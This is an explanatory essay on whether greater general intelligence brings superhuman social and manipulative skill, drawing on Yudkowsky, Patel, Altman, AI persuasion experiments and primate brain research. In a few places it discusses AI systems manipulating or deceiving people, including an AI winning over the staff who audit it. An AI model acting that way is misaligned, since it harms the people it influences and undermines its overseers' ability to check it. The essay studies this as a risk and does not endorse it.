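# Does greater general intelligence bring superhuman social and manipulative skill?

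## What do "intelligence", "social skill" and "superhuman" mean here?

Writers on advanced AI have long disagreed about whether a machine far more intelligent than people would also be far better at influencing them. Those who think it would argue that charm and persuasion come from the brain, as engineering and chess do, so an artificial mind that surpasses people in general should also surpass them at charm. Doubters reply that clever people often handle others badly, that listeners resist, and that influence depends on standing and trust, which thinking alone does not supply. Both sides can now draw on experiments from the last few years in which language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can hold a conversation, argue with thousands of volunteers while researchers measure any change in the volunteers' opinions.

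The answer matters for elections, fundraising and fraud. It also affects whether people can keep control of AI systems, because a system might win over the staff who audit it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks.

### Two senses of intelligence

In the broad sense, "intelligence" means everything that human brains can do and mouse brains cannot. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a web page that accompanies a book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts this with the everyday sense, in which intelligence is whatever nerds have more of than jocks. The broad sense includes an orator's ability to sway a crowd and a soldier's ability to aim. "General intelligence" is the usual name for this whole set of abilities.

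*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence more formally, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes one prefers. The chess computer Deep Blue could do this in chess, even against Garry Kasparov, but in no other domain. Yudkowsky therefore requires an ability to work across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He also requires efficiency, because natural selection produces many kinds of good design too, but very slowly. One of his examples of what such optimization can produce is an argument more likely to persuade a human listener.

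Psychologists usually mean something narrower by "intelligence". They give many people a set of mental tests (vocabulary, number series, puzzles with shapes) and find that those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The common factor behind these scores is called g, and IQ tests estimate it. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and scale the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115 and about 2 percent score above 130. Because g summarises differences between people, it does not measure abilities that everybody shares.

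The claim "intelligence is what makes an orator" is true in the broad sense of intelligence, but may well be false as a claim about g. Two candidates for mayor, one with an IQ of 105 and the other with 130, can both give a speech, while a mouse cannot, and that difference lies mostly in the brain. But the candidate with 105 may be the better speaker. If that happened in half of all such pairs, g would not predict which candidates speak well, and the broad claim would still be true. So a list of charismatic politicians with mediocre test scores does not refute the broad claim, and the difference between humans and mice is not evidence that people with higher IQs have more charm.

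The answer can also depend on whether we compare individuals or nations. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that draws on Garett Jones's work, says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. The post's explanation is that a person's intelligence also benefits the people around them.

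Neither sense applies neatly to machines. A person with a very high IQ score can almost certainly also follow a recipe and plan a journey, because these abilities tend to occur together in people, but they need not in a program. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI intelligence may not be a single quantity. If so, we could not infer anything about an AI's abilities outside an IQ test from an excellent result on it. Researchers who ask whether "more capable" models persuade better therefore need a stand-in for general ability, such as the amount of computation used in training.

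### Four parts of social skill

Suppose a nurse wants a frightened patient to agree to an operation. She notices that he fears the anaesthetic more than the surgery. She expects that statistics will make him withdraw and that hearing about a former patient will calm him. She then finds the right words and tone. He listens in part because she is his nurse and has looked after him for a week. A stranger with the same insight and words might not persuade him.

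The example contains four things: reading people, predicting them, producing the right words and behaviour, and holding a position from which people listen. The first three are mental abilities, but the fourth depends largely on other people, who grant it and can take it away. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues, for example, that Donald Trump has power, regardless of his intelligence, because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. *intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes power as an asset that its holder can only partly transfer.

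Being good at the other three does not automatically bring a position, because winning one honestly takes time and other people's cooperation. Still, people often do win their positions through those abilities, as many politicians have, and a confidence trickster can fake one.

When researchers pay volunteers to chat with an AI system, the experiment doesn't test whether the system could get their attention on its own. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks getting attention is the harder part and calls persuasiveness the "easy" bit.

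### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A car dealer who shows a buyer the true repair history is persuading. If he invents a rival buyer who is due at noon, he is manipulating, because the sale now depends on a false belief and time pressure.

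*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh and reject. It counts deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. It excludes coercion, which removes options by force, and nudging, which changes how options are presented. Simon reserves "persuasion" for reasons that people can inspect, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping.

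The wording matters because researchers dispute how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. They disagree about cases such as a true and relevant story chosen to frighten the listener. Measuring a change of opinion also doesn't show how it came about. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues, who studied 10,101 participants, call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy". It counts every change of mind, whether or not it was achieved by manipulation.

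Honest persuasion and deception may call for different skills. According to *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a deceiver has to work out what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent, while an honest advocate has to do neither. Readiness to manipulate is also distinct from success at it. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed.

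### What counts as superhuman

"Superhuman" is easy to define in chess because there is one game and one ranking, but persuasion has no such ranking. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) offers four tiers for persuasion, which he calls crude.

| Tier | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Median human | An ordinary person |
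| Median professional | A typical salesperson making sales, or a typical diplomat in a negotiation |
| Peak human | Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk, Donald Trump on television |
| Genuinely superhuman | Meaningfully better than peak humans in several important respects |

The people in the third row excel at different things, and there is no reason to think Kissinger, for example, would have been good on television. Linch's tiers cover a wide range of abilities, including building relationships, swaying whole populations, inventing ideologies and deceiving people. Using this broad definition, he places current AI systems between the first two tiers.

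Others use strong words for much more limited abilities. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, his newsletter on AI research, put "superpersuasion" in the headline for experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In those experiments, AI systems beat groups of human persuaders, including four world champions of competitive debating, in typed conversations with strangers that had a median length of 14 minutes. Linch also accepts that result. The two descriptions differ mostly because Clark's headline is about text conversation, while Linch's scale is about influence in general.

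It makes sense to call persuasion superhuman when it is clearly better than that of the best human practitioners. It also makes sense to name the task and conditions each time, as in "superhuman at typed debate with a paid stranger", so that others can check the claim.

### Three claims that people run together

The argument that a very intelligent machine would be a very good persuader contains three separate claims:

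1. Social skill is cognitive: it consists of things that brains do.
2. Social skill rises with general ability.
3. Social skill can rise far beyond the level of the best humans.

A skill can depend on the brain without depending mainly on general intelligence, because some skills rely more on a specialised faculty or on long practice. Perfect pitch, for example, depends on the brain, but it would be odd to expect it of someone because she is good at algebra.

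The second can also be true without the third. A bright child learns noughts and crosses faster than a dull one, but any attentive adult can play it perfectly, so even a machine of unlimited intelligence could do no better than draw with her. A task's skill ceiling is the best performance it allows, however able the performer. The ceiling is low in noughts and crosses, but in chess it turned out to be far above the best humans. Persuasion might resemble either game, and the answer may differ between getting a stranger to donate a pound and getting him to leave his church.

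The second claim also has several versions, depending on whether one compares species, people or AI models, and evidence for one version is weak evidence for another. If intelligence includes making persuasive arguments, as it does in Yudkowsky's definition, then a machine that cannot persuade is to that extent less intelligent, and the second claim becomes partly true by definition. Yudkowsky warned in the same paper that "Choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." A test of the claim has to measure general ability by something other than success at persuasion.

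### How to read a correlation

Researchers who compare people usually report a correlation coefficient, written r. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two quantities rise together in perfect step; at 0, there is no straight-line relation between them; at −1, one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Here are five invented salespeople, with an average IQ of 100 and average weekly sales of 3:

| Person | IQ | Sales | IQ minus average | Sales minus average | Product |
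| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 90 | 2 | −10 | −1 | 10 |
| Ben | 95 | 4 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| Cara | 100 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Dev | 105 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Eve | 110 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 15, the squared IQ differences to 250, and the squared sales differences to 10. Dividing the sum of the products by the square root of the product of the other two sums gives r = 15 / √(250 × 10) = 15 / 50 = 0.3.

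Five people are far too few to conclude anything, but suppose that r = 0.3 held in a large population with bell-shaped scores. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher IQ would then sell more about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in sales that is associated with IQ, here 9 percent. For comparison, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation, 0.87, between an AI model's and professional fact-checkers' counts of the factual claims in the same conversations.

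A correlation does not show which quantity causes the other, if either does. It also depends on the range of people measured, and usually shrinks when they are similar in intelligence, as in a firm that hires only people with IQs above 120. A trend among people with IQs between 85 and 130 is a poor guide to a mind far outside that range.

### How to read a change of attitude

Researchers mostly report the results of persuasion experiments in percentage points (pp). Volunteers rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. A control group gives the same ratings but has no persuasive conversation. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the first group ends at 52 and the control group at 42, the persuasive effect is 10 pp, which is the first group's 12-point rise minus the 2-point rise that happened without persuasion. Simon illustrates a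 ten-point shift with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 percentage points. This is a gain of 2.26 percentage points, which Hackenburg and colleagues correctly describe as 27 percent more persuasive.

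The points also don't show what share of people changed sides. An average of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that a fifth of the group moved by fifty and the rest didn't move. A modest move can be enough to change sides, as when someone goes from 45 to 55. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' average effect was about 14 pp, yet 48 percent of the people who began as opponents of the assigned position ended up supporting it. For the groups of human persuaders, that share was 24 to 34 percent.

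The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with a chat about a neutral topic. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control participants read information cards that already favoured one side, so an effect of 10 percentage points there would be in addition to any effect of reading the cards.

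## What is the argument that charisma and persuasion grow with intelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2006 that people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of book learning. *The Power of Intelligence*, his essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, says they picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. People with this image tend to say that success takes more than intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that charisma also comes from the brain.

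He made the point at more length in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) compares a starving professor with an IQ of 160 to a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120. He agrees that the executive may have succeeded through other qualities, such as enthusiasm and social skills, but points out that these are cognitive too, and that animals such as chimpanzees and mice can't run companies or network skillfully. So he thinks we should imagine an AI far beyond human intelligence as also being superhumanly persuasive and far better than people at predicting and manipulating social situations.

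In *Isn't intelligence overrated?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares add that many of the brain processes behind charisma are unconscious. This answers the easy objection that charm is instinct and has nothing to do with thinking. A person's brain produces their charm even if they have no idea how they do it.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among the abilities of a superintelligence, which he defines, in Brundage's (2015) summary, as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

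### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky doesn't set out his premises in a list, but the argument needs five of them:

1. Social skill is the work of the brain.
2. It belongs to the set of abilities that make up general intelligence in the broad sense.
3. A machine could have the whole set.
4. The abilities in the set rise together, so a machine that becomes far better at the others also becomes far better at the social ones.
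5. The best humans are well below the highest level of social skill that is possible.

If all five are true, a machine far more intelligent than people would also be far better at charming, persuading and manipulating them.

Social skill almost certainly depends mostly on the brain. Three glasses of wine can make a man much more or much less charming by acting on his brain, without changing his face or voice box. Height, good looks and a deep voice also help, and an AI has none of these by nature, but they don't account for most of the difference between a good speaker and a bad one.

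This alone is not enough, as the example of perfect pitch showed, so the argument also depends on its second premise, that social skill is part of general intelligence. Yudkowsky supports this premise by comparing humans with mice.

### What the comparison with mice can show

The comparison between humans and mice is good evidence that giving speeches and building bridges are both cognitive, but it doesn't show whether they depend on the same thing. Humans would do both and mice would do neither if a single general ability produced both skills. The same would be true if the brain had two separate systems, one for dealing with people and one for dealing with objects, and our ancestors happened to acquire both. These two theories have very different implications for AI. If there is one general ability, improving a machine at engineering should also improve it at persuasion, whereas if there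 are two systems, engineers could build the one for objects and never build the one for people.

To choose between the theories, we would want cases in which one ability varies while the other stays the same. Yudkowsky thinks the professor and the pop star are very weak evidence, even though they look like such a case, because the differences between humans are small. In his chapter he describes g as a summary of "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". His reason is biological. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each one, independently of the others. The chance that an animal has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the adaptation would almost never work. Natural selection can only build complicated machinery out of genes that are already common, so everyone ends up with the machinery and individuals differ in smaller ways, as robins all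 have wings but vary in how smooth their feathers are.

This is a good reason not to treat a socially awkward professor as a refutation, but it applies equally if humans have separate mental systems for dealing with people and with objects. Everyone would still have both systems, and professors and pop stars would differ only in small variations within them. The biology therefore weakens an objection to the argument but doesn't support the premise that the abilities rise together.

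### Do the abilities rise together?

Yudkowsky's best argument for that premise is that people can do many things evolution never prepared them for. In MIRI's essay he lists smallpox, aeroplanes, wheat and fire, and says that "one trick" dealt with all of them. Our ancestors had no aeroplanes, so natural selection can't have given us a special talent for designing them, and we must be using some more general ability. If one ability lets us do so many unrelated things, he thinks, we shouldn't be surprised when a machine with more of it does better at all of them.

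But social skill differs from aeroplane design. Our ancestors did have other people around them, so natural selection could have given us special abilities for dealing with them. In the opening section of his chapter, Yudkowsky writes that humans evolved to model other humans, and that we do it by putting ourselves in their place, which works because their minds resemble our own. A woman who wants to know whether a remark will hurt her sister can imagine hearing it herself. A mind very unlike a human one couldn't use this shortcut, however good it was at designing aeroplanes.

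A machine might not need to share human feelings to predict what people will do. Physicists predict atoms very well without empathizing with them, and a sufficiently able machine could perhaps study people in the same way. Its social skill would then depend on how much it had studied people and how predictable they are, as well as on its general ability, so it could be brilliant at mathematics for some time before it was any good at persuasion.

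Yudkowsky also warns in the chapter against assuming that an AI will resemble a human. He says that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. This complicates his own argument, because if artificial minds can differ so much, we can't assume that skills in engineering and persuasion occur together in machines just because they do in humans.

Today's language models are less alien than the machines he had in mind in 2006, because they learn from text that people wrote, and much of that text shows people pleading, flirting, selling and quarrelling. This makes a model more likely to pick up social skill. That skill would come from the training text, though, and a system trained only on mathematical proofs might be just as intelligent in other respects and have no social skill.

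One of the two remaining premises is that a machine could in principle have the full set of human abilities. Few people deny this, and even the critic whose objection comes next accepts it for politicians' skills. The other premise is a definition. Yudkowsky and Soares reserve "artificial intelligence" for a machine that has all of these abilities, so a program that proves theorems but can't charm people isn't a counterexample. Their definition doesn't establish whether the systems companies build will have all of them.

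Yudkowsky argues that there is plenty of room above the best humans by comparing minds on a wider scale. He considers replacing Einstein with Otto von Bismarck, the nineteenth-century statesman and diplomatic genius, as our picture of great intelligence. He thinks this would repeat the mistake of using Einstein, since the whole range from the village idiot to Bismarck is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. This is a fair reason to doubt that Bismarck's brain was close to the best possible. But persuasion also depends on the listener, and a scale of minds doesn't show how much further a listener can be moved, so it doesn't settle how high the ceiling on persuasive skill is.

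### Patel's objection: intelligence or power?

In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided the criticism was right, because he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

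One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract ideas, the kind that shape-rotation puzzles test. But Patel says the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent in this sense, since physicists, for example, don't run the world. He suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. So the claim that intelligence brings influence is trivial under the first definition and seems false under the second.

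The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky's definition, unlike Patel's, requires efficiency. In his October 2008 post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he proposed dividing what a mind achieves by the resources it uses. Once Stalin ruled the Soviet Union, he could have a canal dug by signing a piece of paper. A village headman who talks his neighbours into digging a ditch achieves much less but may show more skill. Stalin's rise is better evidence of his abilities than anything he did in power, because he was a cobbler's son who started with very little. Even his rise was partly luck. Many revolutionaries may have been about as able as he was, and ranking them by results picks out the one who was lucky.

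The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But even a wide range of achievements can come from resources rather than intelligence, so a measure of intelligence still has to divide by the resources used. A dictator can achieve goals in physics without knowing any physics by employing physicists, as Stalin did to get an atomic bomb.

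The second half of the dilemma contains a mistake about extremes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that IQ and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which would be a strong relation. Take someone whose power is one in a million. That puts him about 4.75 standard deviations above average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and for IQ it is 15 points). His expected IQ is then

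100 + 0.5 × 4.75 × 15 ≈ 136.

In a population of a million, about 8,000 people would have a higher IQ than that. So even if intelligence greatly helped people gain power, we should expect the most powerful person to be much less intelligent than the most intelligent one. The fact that physicists don't run the world therefore doesn't show that intelligence contributes little to power.

One reader replied to Patel with a more useful question: would Trump achieve more of his goals if he had ten more IQ points and everything else stayed the same? Another asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. These questions are about what intelligence adds for a given person, rather than who comes top, as in Patel's examples. Politicians may also be more intelligent than they seem, as *intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests, because people don't usually think of the mental side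 of charisma as intelligence.

### What Patel concedes, and what remains

The best reply to Patel is that there are other definitions of intelligence besides his two. Yudkowsky and Soares use a broad one that includes a politician's feel for an audience, regardless of the politician's office. Patel accepts the main premise of this reply when he writes that whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind.

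A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* goes further, arguing that with the right training data, one AI could understand both physics and people, and thousands of copies of it could work together. Among humans, a brilliant physicist may understand people badly, and a politician may not know what physics would let him do with his authority, so groups need both types and have to get them to cooperate. If the commenter is right, we can infer little about machines from how rarely one human has both talents.

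Patel has two good points left. The first is that companies make their AI systems more capable by training them on particular tasks of economic value, such as coding, and he sees no strong connection between that and power. His concession is about what a digital mind could contain, and it doesn't imply that a system will acquire a politician's skills as it gets better at coding. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks more broadly whether progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to "fuzzy" ones, where it's hard to say what counts as a good result. He regards persuasion as a rare fuzzy task for which we can compare test results with what happens in the world.

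His other point is that power comes from authority and trust, which other people have to give. Yudkowsky answers a cruder version of this objection in the MIRI essay. When people ask where an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans didn't find banknotes in the forest either. Humans invented money, as they invented guns, so it makes little sense to treat money and guns as alternatives to intelligence. That is true of the species over thousands of years, but a single newcomer can't invent a currency unless other people accept it. Yudkowsky himself says that money exists because we go on believing in it.

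Patel's example of what intelligence does for a society is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick got little out of his invention, but a country with many people like him could build a global empire. Patel expects something similar from AI, with automated firms outcompeting everyone else through ordinary competition. One of his readers remarks that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself. This may well be a route to great power, but it doesn't require charm, so expecting advanced AI to be powerful is not a reason to expect it to be persuasive.

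### Altman's forecast

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have some very strange results (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). His prediction fits awkwardly with the argument that persuasion grows with intelligence.

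This forecast is partly true by definition. General intelligence in the broad sense includes persuasion, so superhuman persuasion has to arrive before superhuman general intelligence or at the same time. The forecast's substantive claim is that it will arrive well before.

If Altman is right about that, superhuman persuasion doesn't require superhuman general intelligence. The fact that AI is still worse than people at many things would then be less reassuring, because it might become able to manipulate people before it catches up in other areas. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect superhuman persuasion to come first, but it doesn't rule that out.

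The forecast could come true in two ways. Persuasive skill might rise with general ability but exceed the human level early, perhaps because even the best human persuaders forget facts and get tired. In that case the fourth premise holds, and each more intelligent system should persuade better than the last. Or persuasion might be a fairly separate skill that developers can train directly, much as they built superhuman chess programs that could do nothing else. Then a system could be a superb persuader but otherwise mediocre, and making it more intelligent might not make it much more persuasive.

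So even if AI systems become superhuman persuaders early, this won't show that charisma grows with intelligence. It also isn't clear that the forecast has come true. Tadepalli accepts that current systems beat expert humans in experiments, but he finds no sign of comparable power in the 2026 American midterm elections.

Altman later discussed whether an AI could run OpenAI with the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Cowen thought the public side of a chief executive's job would be difficult for an AI. Altman answered that if he could pretend to be a politician, which doesn't come naturally to him, an AI could too. This is a reasonable argument that the skill can be learned, but Altman's ability to get by as a politician doesn't show whether a machine could be a great one.

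Cowen also asked about the intangible knowledge a company needs to make deals in a country with different laws and expectations. Altman said that he would bring in human experts, and that he didn't expect GPT-6, then OpenAI's next major model, to have such knowledge. He also hoped that GPT-6 would be a large step forward in science, so he thought a model could improve greatly at one kind of thinking while still lacking some of the knowledge people use to deal with each other.

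Altman worried less about deliberate manipulation than about a model that talks to the whole world and subtly convinces people of something without intending to. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. The kind of influence Altman described might need very little social skill, since it would come from the number of people who talk to the same model. Evidence of such influence therefore wouldn't support either of the two explanations of his forecast. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to compare models that differ in general ability but have had the same training in persuasion, and then models with the same general ability but different training in persuasion.

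## Did human intelligence evolve for social competition?

People may use one general ability to build bridges and win arguments, or they may have separate mental systems for objects and for other people. Biologists have approached this question by asking why large brains evolved. An adult human's brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, as the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar notes in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998). Natural selection wouldn't maintain an organ that uses so much energy without a large benefit, and one popular theory is that the benefit came from handling rivals and allies.

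This theory seems to support the view that more intelligence brings more social skill. But some people argue from it that if our ancestors competed socially for millions of years, humans may already be about as persuasive as anything can be.

### Plot and counter-plot

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in *The social function of intellect* (1976), was puzzled that apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories, yet he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying each other. A researcher who tried it couldn't work out in advance which probe to use or where to put it, and had to copy an experienced chimpanzee. The gorillas that Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play.

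Humphrey concluded that the hard problems were social. A monkey has a reason to keep its group together, because the group protects it while it learns from its elders. But it also gains by outmanoeuvring the others for food and mates. Each move it makes changes what the others do next, so Humphrey compared social life to chess, where a player has to plan several moves ahead against an opponent who is also planning.

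This could start an arms race. Suppose a young baboon finds food and looks away from it until a stronger male has gone past. He eats better than his rivals and leaves more offspring, so if the trick depends partly on inherited abilities, those abilities spread. Once many baboons can play the trick, a baboon that sees through it gains food, and the ability to detect deception spreads too. Deceivers then need a better trick. No level of cleverness is enough for long, because rivals keep becoming harder to fool, whereas termites don't become much harder to catch as chimpanzees get cleverer.

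Humphrey calls this process a ratchet. He expected it to stop when intelligence became a burden, probably because animals would lose too much time to social disputes. He argues that an animal that spends all morning socialising has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon.

The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in 1988 under the name "Machiavellian intelligence". Its supporters pointed to tactical deception and coalitions, in which animals join forces against others. Both are rarer or simpler outside the primates, though Dunbar admits that the early evidence was anecdotal at best. Field observers have since reported more deception in primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that scientists associate with reasoning.

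Many researchers now prefer the name "social brain hypothesis" to "Machiavellian hypothesis", but Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, use the two names for different ideas. For them, the Machiavellian hypothesis is about the benefits of political scheming, while the social brain hypothesis is about holding a group together so that its members can solve problems such as avoiding predators. An animal can be good at keeping the peace without being a good liar, so evidence that brains grew for social life does not by itself show that they grew for manipulation.

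### Brain size and group size

Dunbar tested the social theory against ecological ones in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He used group size as a rough measure of how complicated an animal's social life is. His main measure of the brain was the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain.

Across 36 primate genera (groups of closely related species), the ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in average group size. In the 1998 article he also reports that neocortex size didn't correlate with any of his ecological measures, including the share of fruit in the diet and the size of the animals' range.

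Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, gives the equation of the line, where N is group size and R is the neocortex ratio:

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ R

According to this equation, a species with twice the neocortex ratio of another should live in groups about ten times as large, because 2 to the power of 3.389 is roughly 10.5. A human neocortex has a volume of about 1,006 cubic centimetres and the rest of the brain about 245, so the human neocortex ratio is 4.1. For that ratio, the equation predicts a group of 148 people. "Dunbar's number", the popular claim that a person can maintain stable relationships with about 150 others, comes from this prediction.

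Dunbar then looked for human groups of this size. Among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, he found camps averaging 38 people, tribes averaging 1,155, and clans or villages of intermediate size, which averaged 148 in the nine societies with accurate counts. The match is striking, but the test was lenient because Dunbar asked only whether people had any groups of the predicted size. A society organised on three scales therefore had three chances to match the prediction.

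The prediction is also very uncertain. The human neocortex ratio is about 50 percent higher than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend his line far beyond his data. He gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 231 people. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with more data and with methods that allow for shared ancestry. (Two species of baboon may both have large brains and large groups because their common ancestor did, so they aren't independent evidence.) Their preferred analysis, of 71 species, gave an average human group size of 69, with an interval of 4 to 292. The other analyses in the main paper gave averages from 16 to 109. One in the supplement gave an average of 134, which is closer to Dunbar's figure, but its interval was 7 to 583.

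Nobody can derive a limit on the number of human friendships from monkey brains. The social brain hypothesis could still be true, because a trend can be real but too loose to give a useful number for one unusual species. Lindenfors and colleagues say several studies have found a correlation between neocortex size and group size, although most of those studies reused the same brain measurements and some other studies found no significant relationship.

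### Fruit or company?

DeCasien, Williams and Higham challenged this idea more directly in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). They grouped the species by diet as leaf-eaters, fruit-eaters, eaters of both, and omnivores, and recorded group size, social system and mating system. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size but the social measures did not. Primates that eat fruit or meat have larger brains than those that live mostly on leaves.

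Results in this field depend heavily on researchers' choices of data and statistical methods. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, repeated the same kind of analysis with different combinations of variables. A p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if none existed, and researchers conventionally count anything below 0.05 as significant. For the number of males in a group, the p-value ranged from 0.039 to 0.780, depending on which other variables were included. A previously significant link between fruit and brain size also disappeared when the team used a larger dataset.

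*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) analysed 128 species using a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Leaf-eating species tended to have smaller brains. Species in which both sexes have several mates within one group tended to have larger brains than species in which a male visits females who live apart. But group size, Dunbar's original measure, had a slightly negative effect, apparently because of lemurs and their relatives.

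Dunbar has a good reply to the dietary studies. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), he argues that predators made large groups advantageous, large groups required larger brains, and fruit supplied the energy for them. Diet would then predict brain size even though large brains evolved for group living. When Shultz and Dunbar pooled 44 published analyses, social measures were consistently related to the size of the neocortex and of the whole brain, whereas diet was related to brain size relative to body size. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about which measure of brain size matters.

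Social life probably contributed to the growth of primate brains. Studies disagree on whether it contributed more than food did, and few measure anything as specific as persuasion or deception.

### Monkeys, apes and toddlers

Shultz and Dunbar also provide the best biological evidence that social and practical abilities rise together. They recorded which behaviours field researchers had seen in each species and looked for patterns across 68 genera. Deception, coalitions, tool use, innovation and learning from others tended to occur in the same animals. A single underlying dimension that included all five accounted for 52 percent of the variation in the behaviours. Shultz and Dunbar think that primates evolved an increasingly general ability to solve both social and ecological problems.

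This supports the premise that the abilities belong together, but only for comparisons between species. As with humans and mice, separate systems that grew together would produce the same pattern. The records are also uneven, because researchers are more likely to have seen a rare behaviour in a species they have studied a lot. Shultz and Dunbar tried to correct for this using the number of publications on each species.

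Comparisons between humans and other apes suggest a more specialised advantage. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or using a gesture to find something. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but much better than both apes on the social ones.

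Herrmann and colleagues explain this with the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which says that humans evolved special social abilities that let children learn from the people around them, and that much of our later skill with numbers and machines comes from that learning. If the theory is right, our ancestors could have become much better at dealing with each other without improving as much at dealing with objects. One objection to the experiment is that the testers were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. The social tasks also tested the skills needed to learn from others, and someone with those skills is not necessarily good at manipulating people.

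### Does a social origin make intelligence social?

Humphrey thought that the intelligence our ancestors developed for dealing with each other was essentially the same intelligence that later produced philosophy and science. Even if he was right, a mind with more of this intelligence would not necessarily have more social skill.

But the origin of an ability doesn't determine what it is good for now. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, yet birds that fly better aren't necessarily warmer. Similarly, humans may have evolved abstract reasoning through social competition, but that reasoning may now be largely independent of charm.

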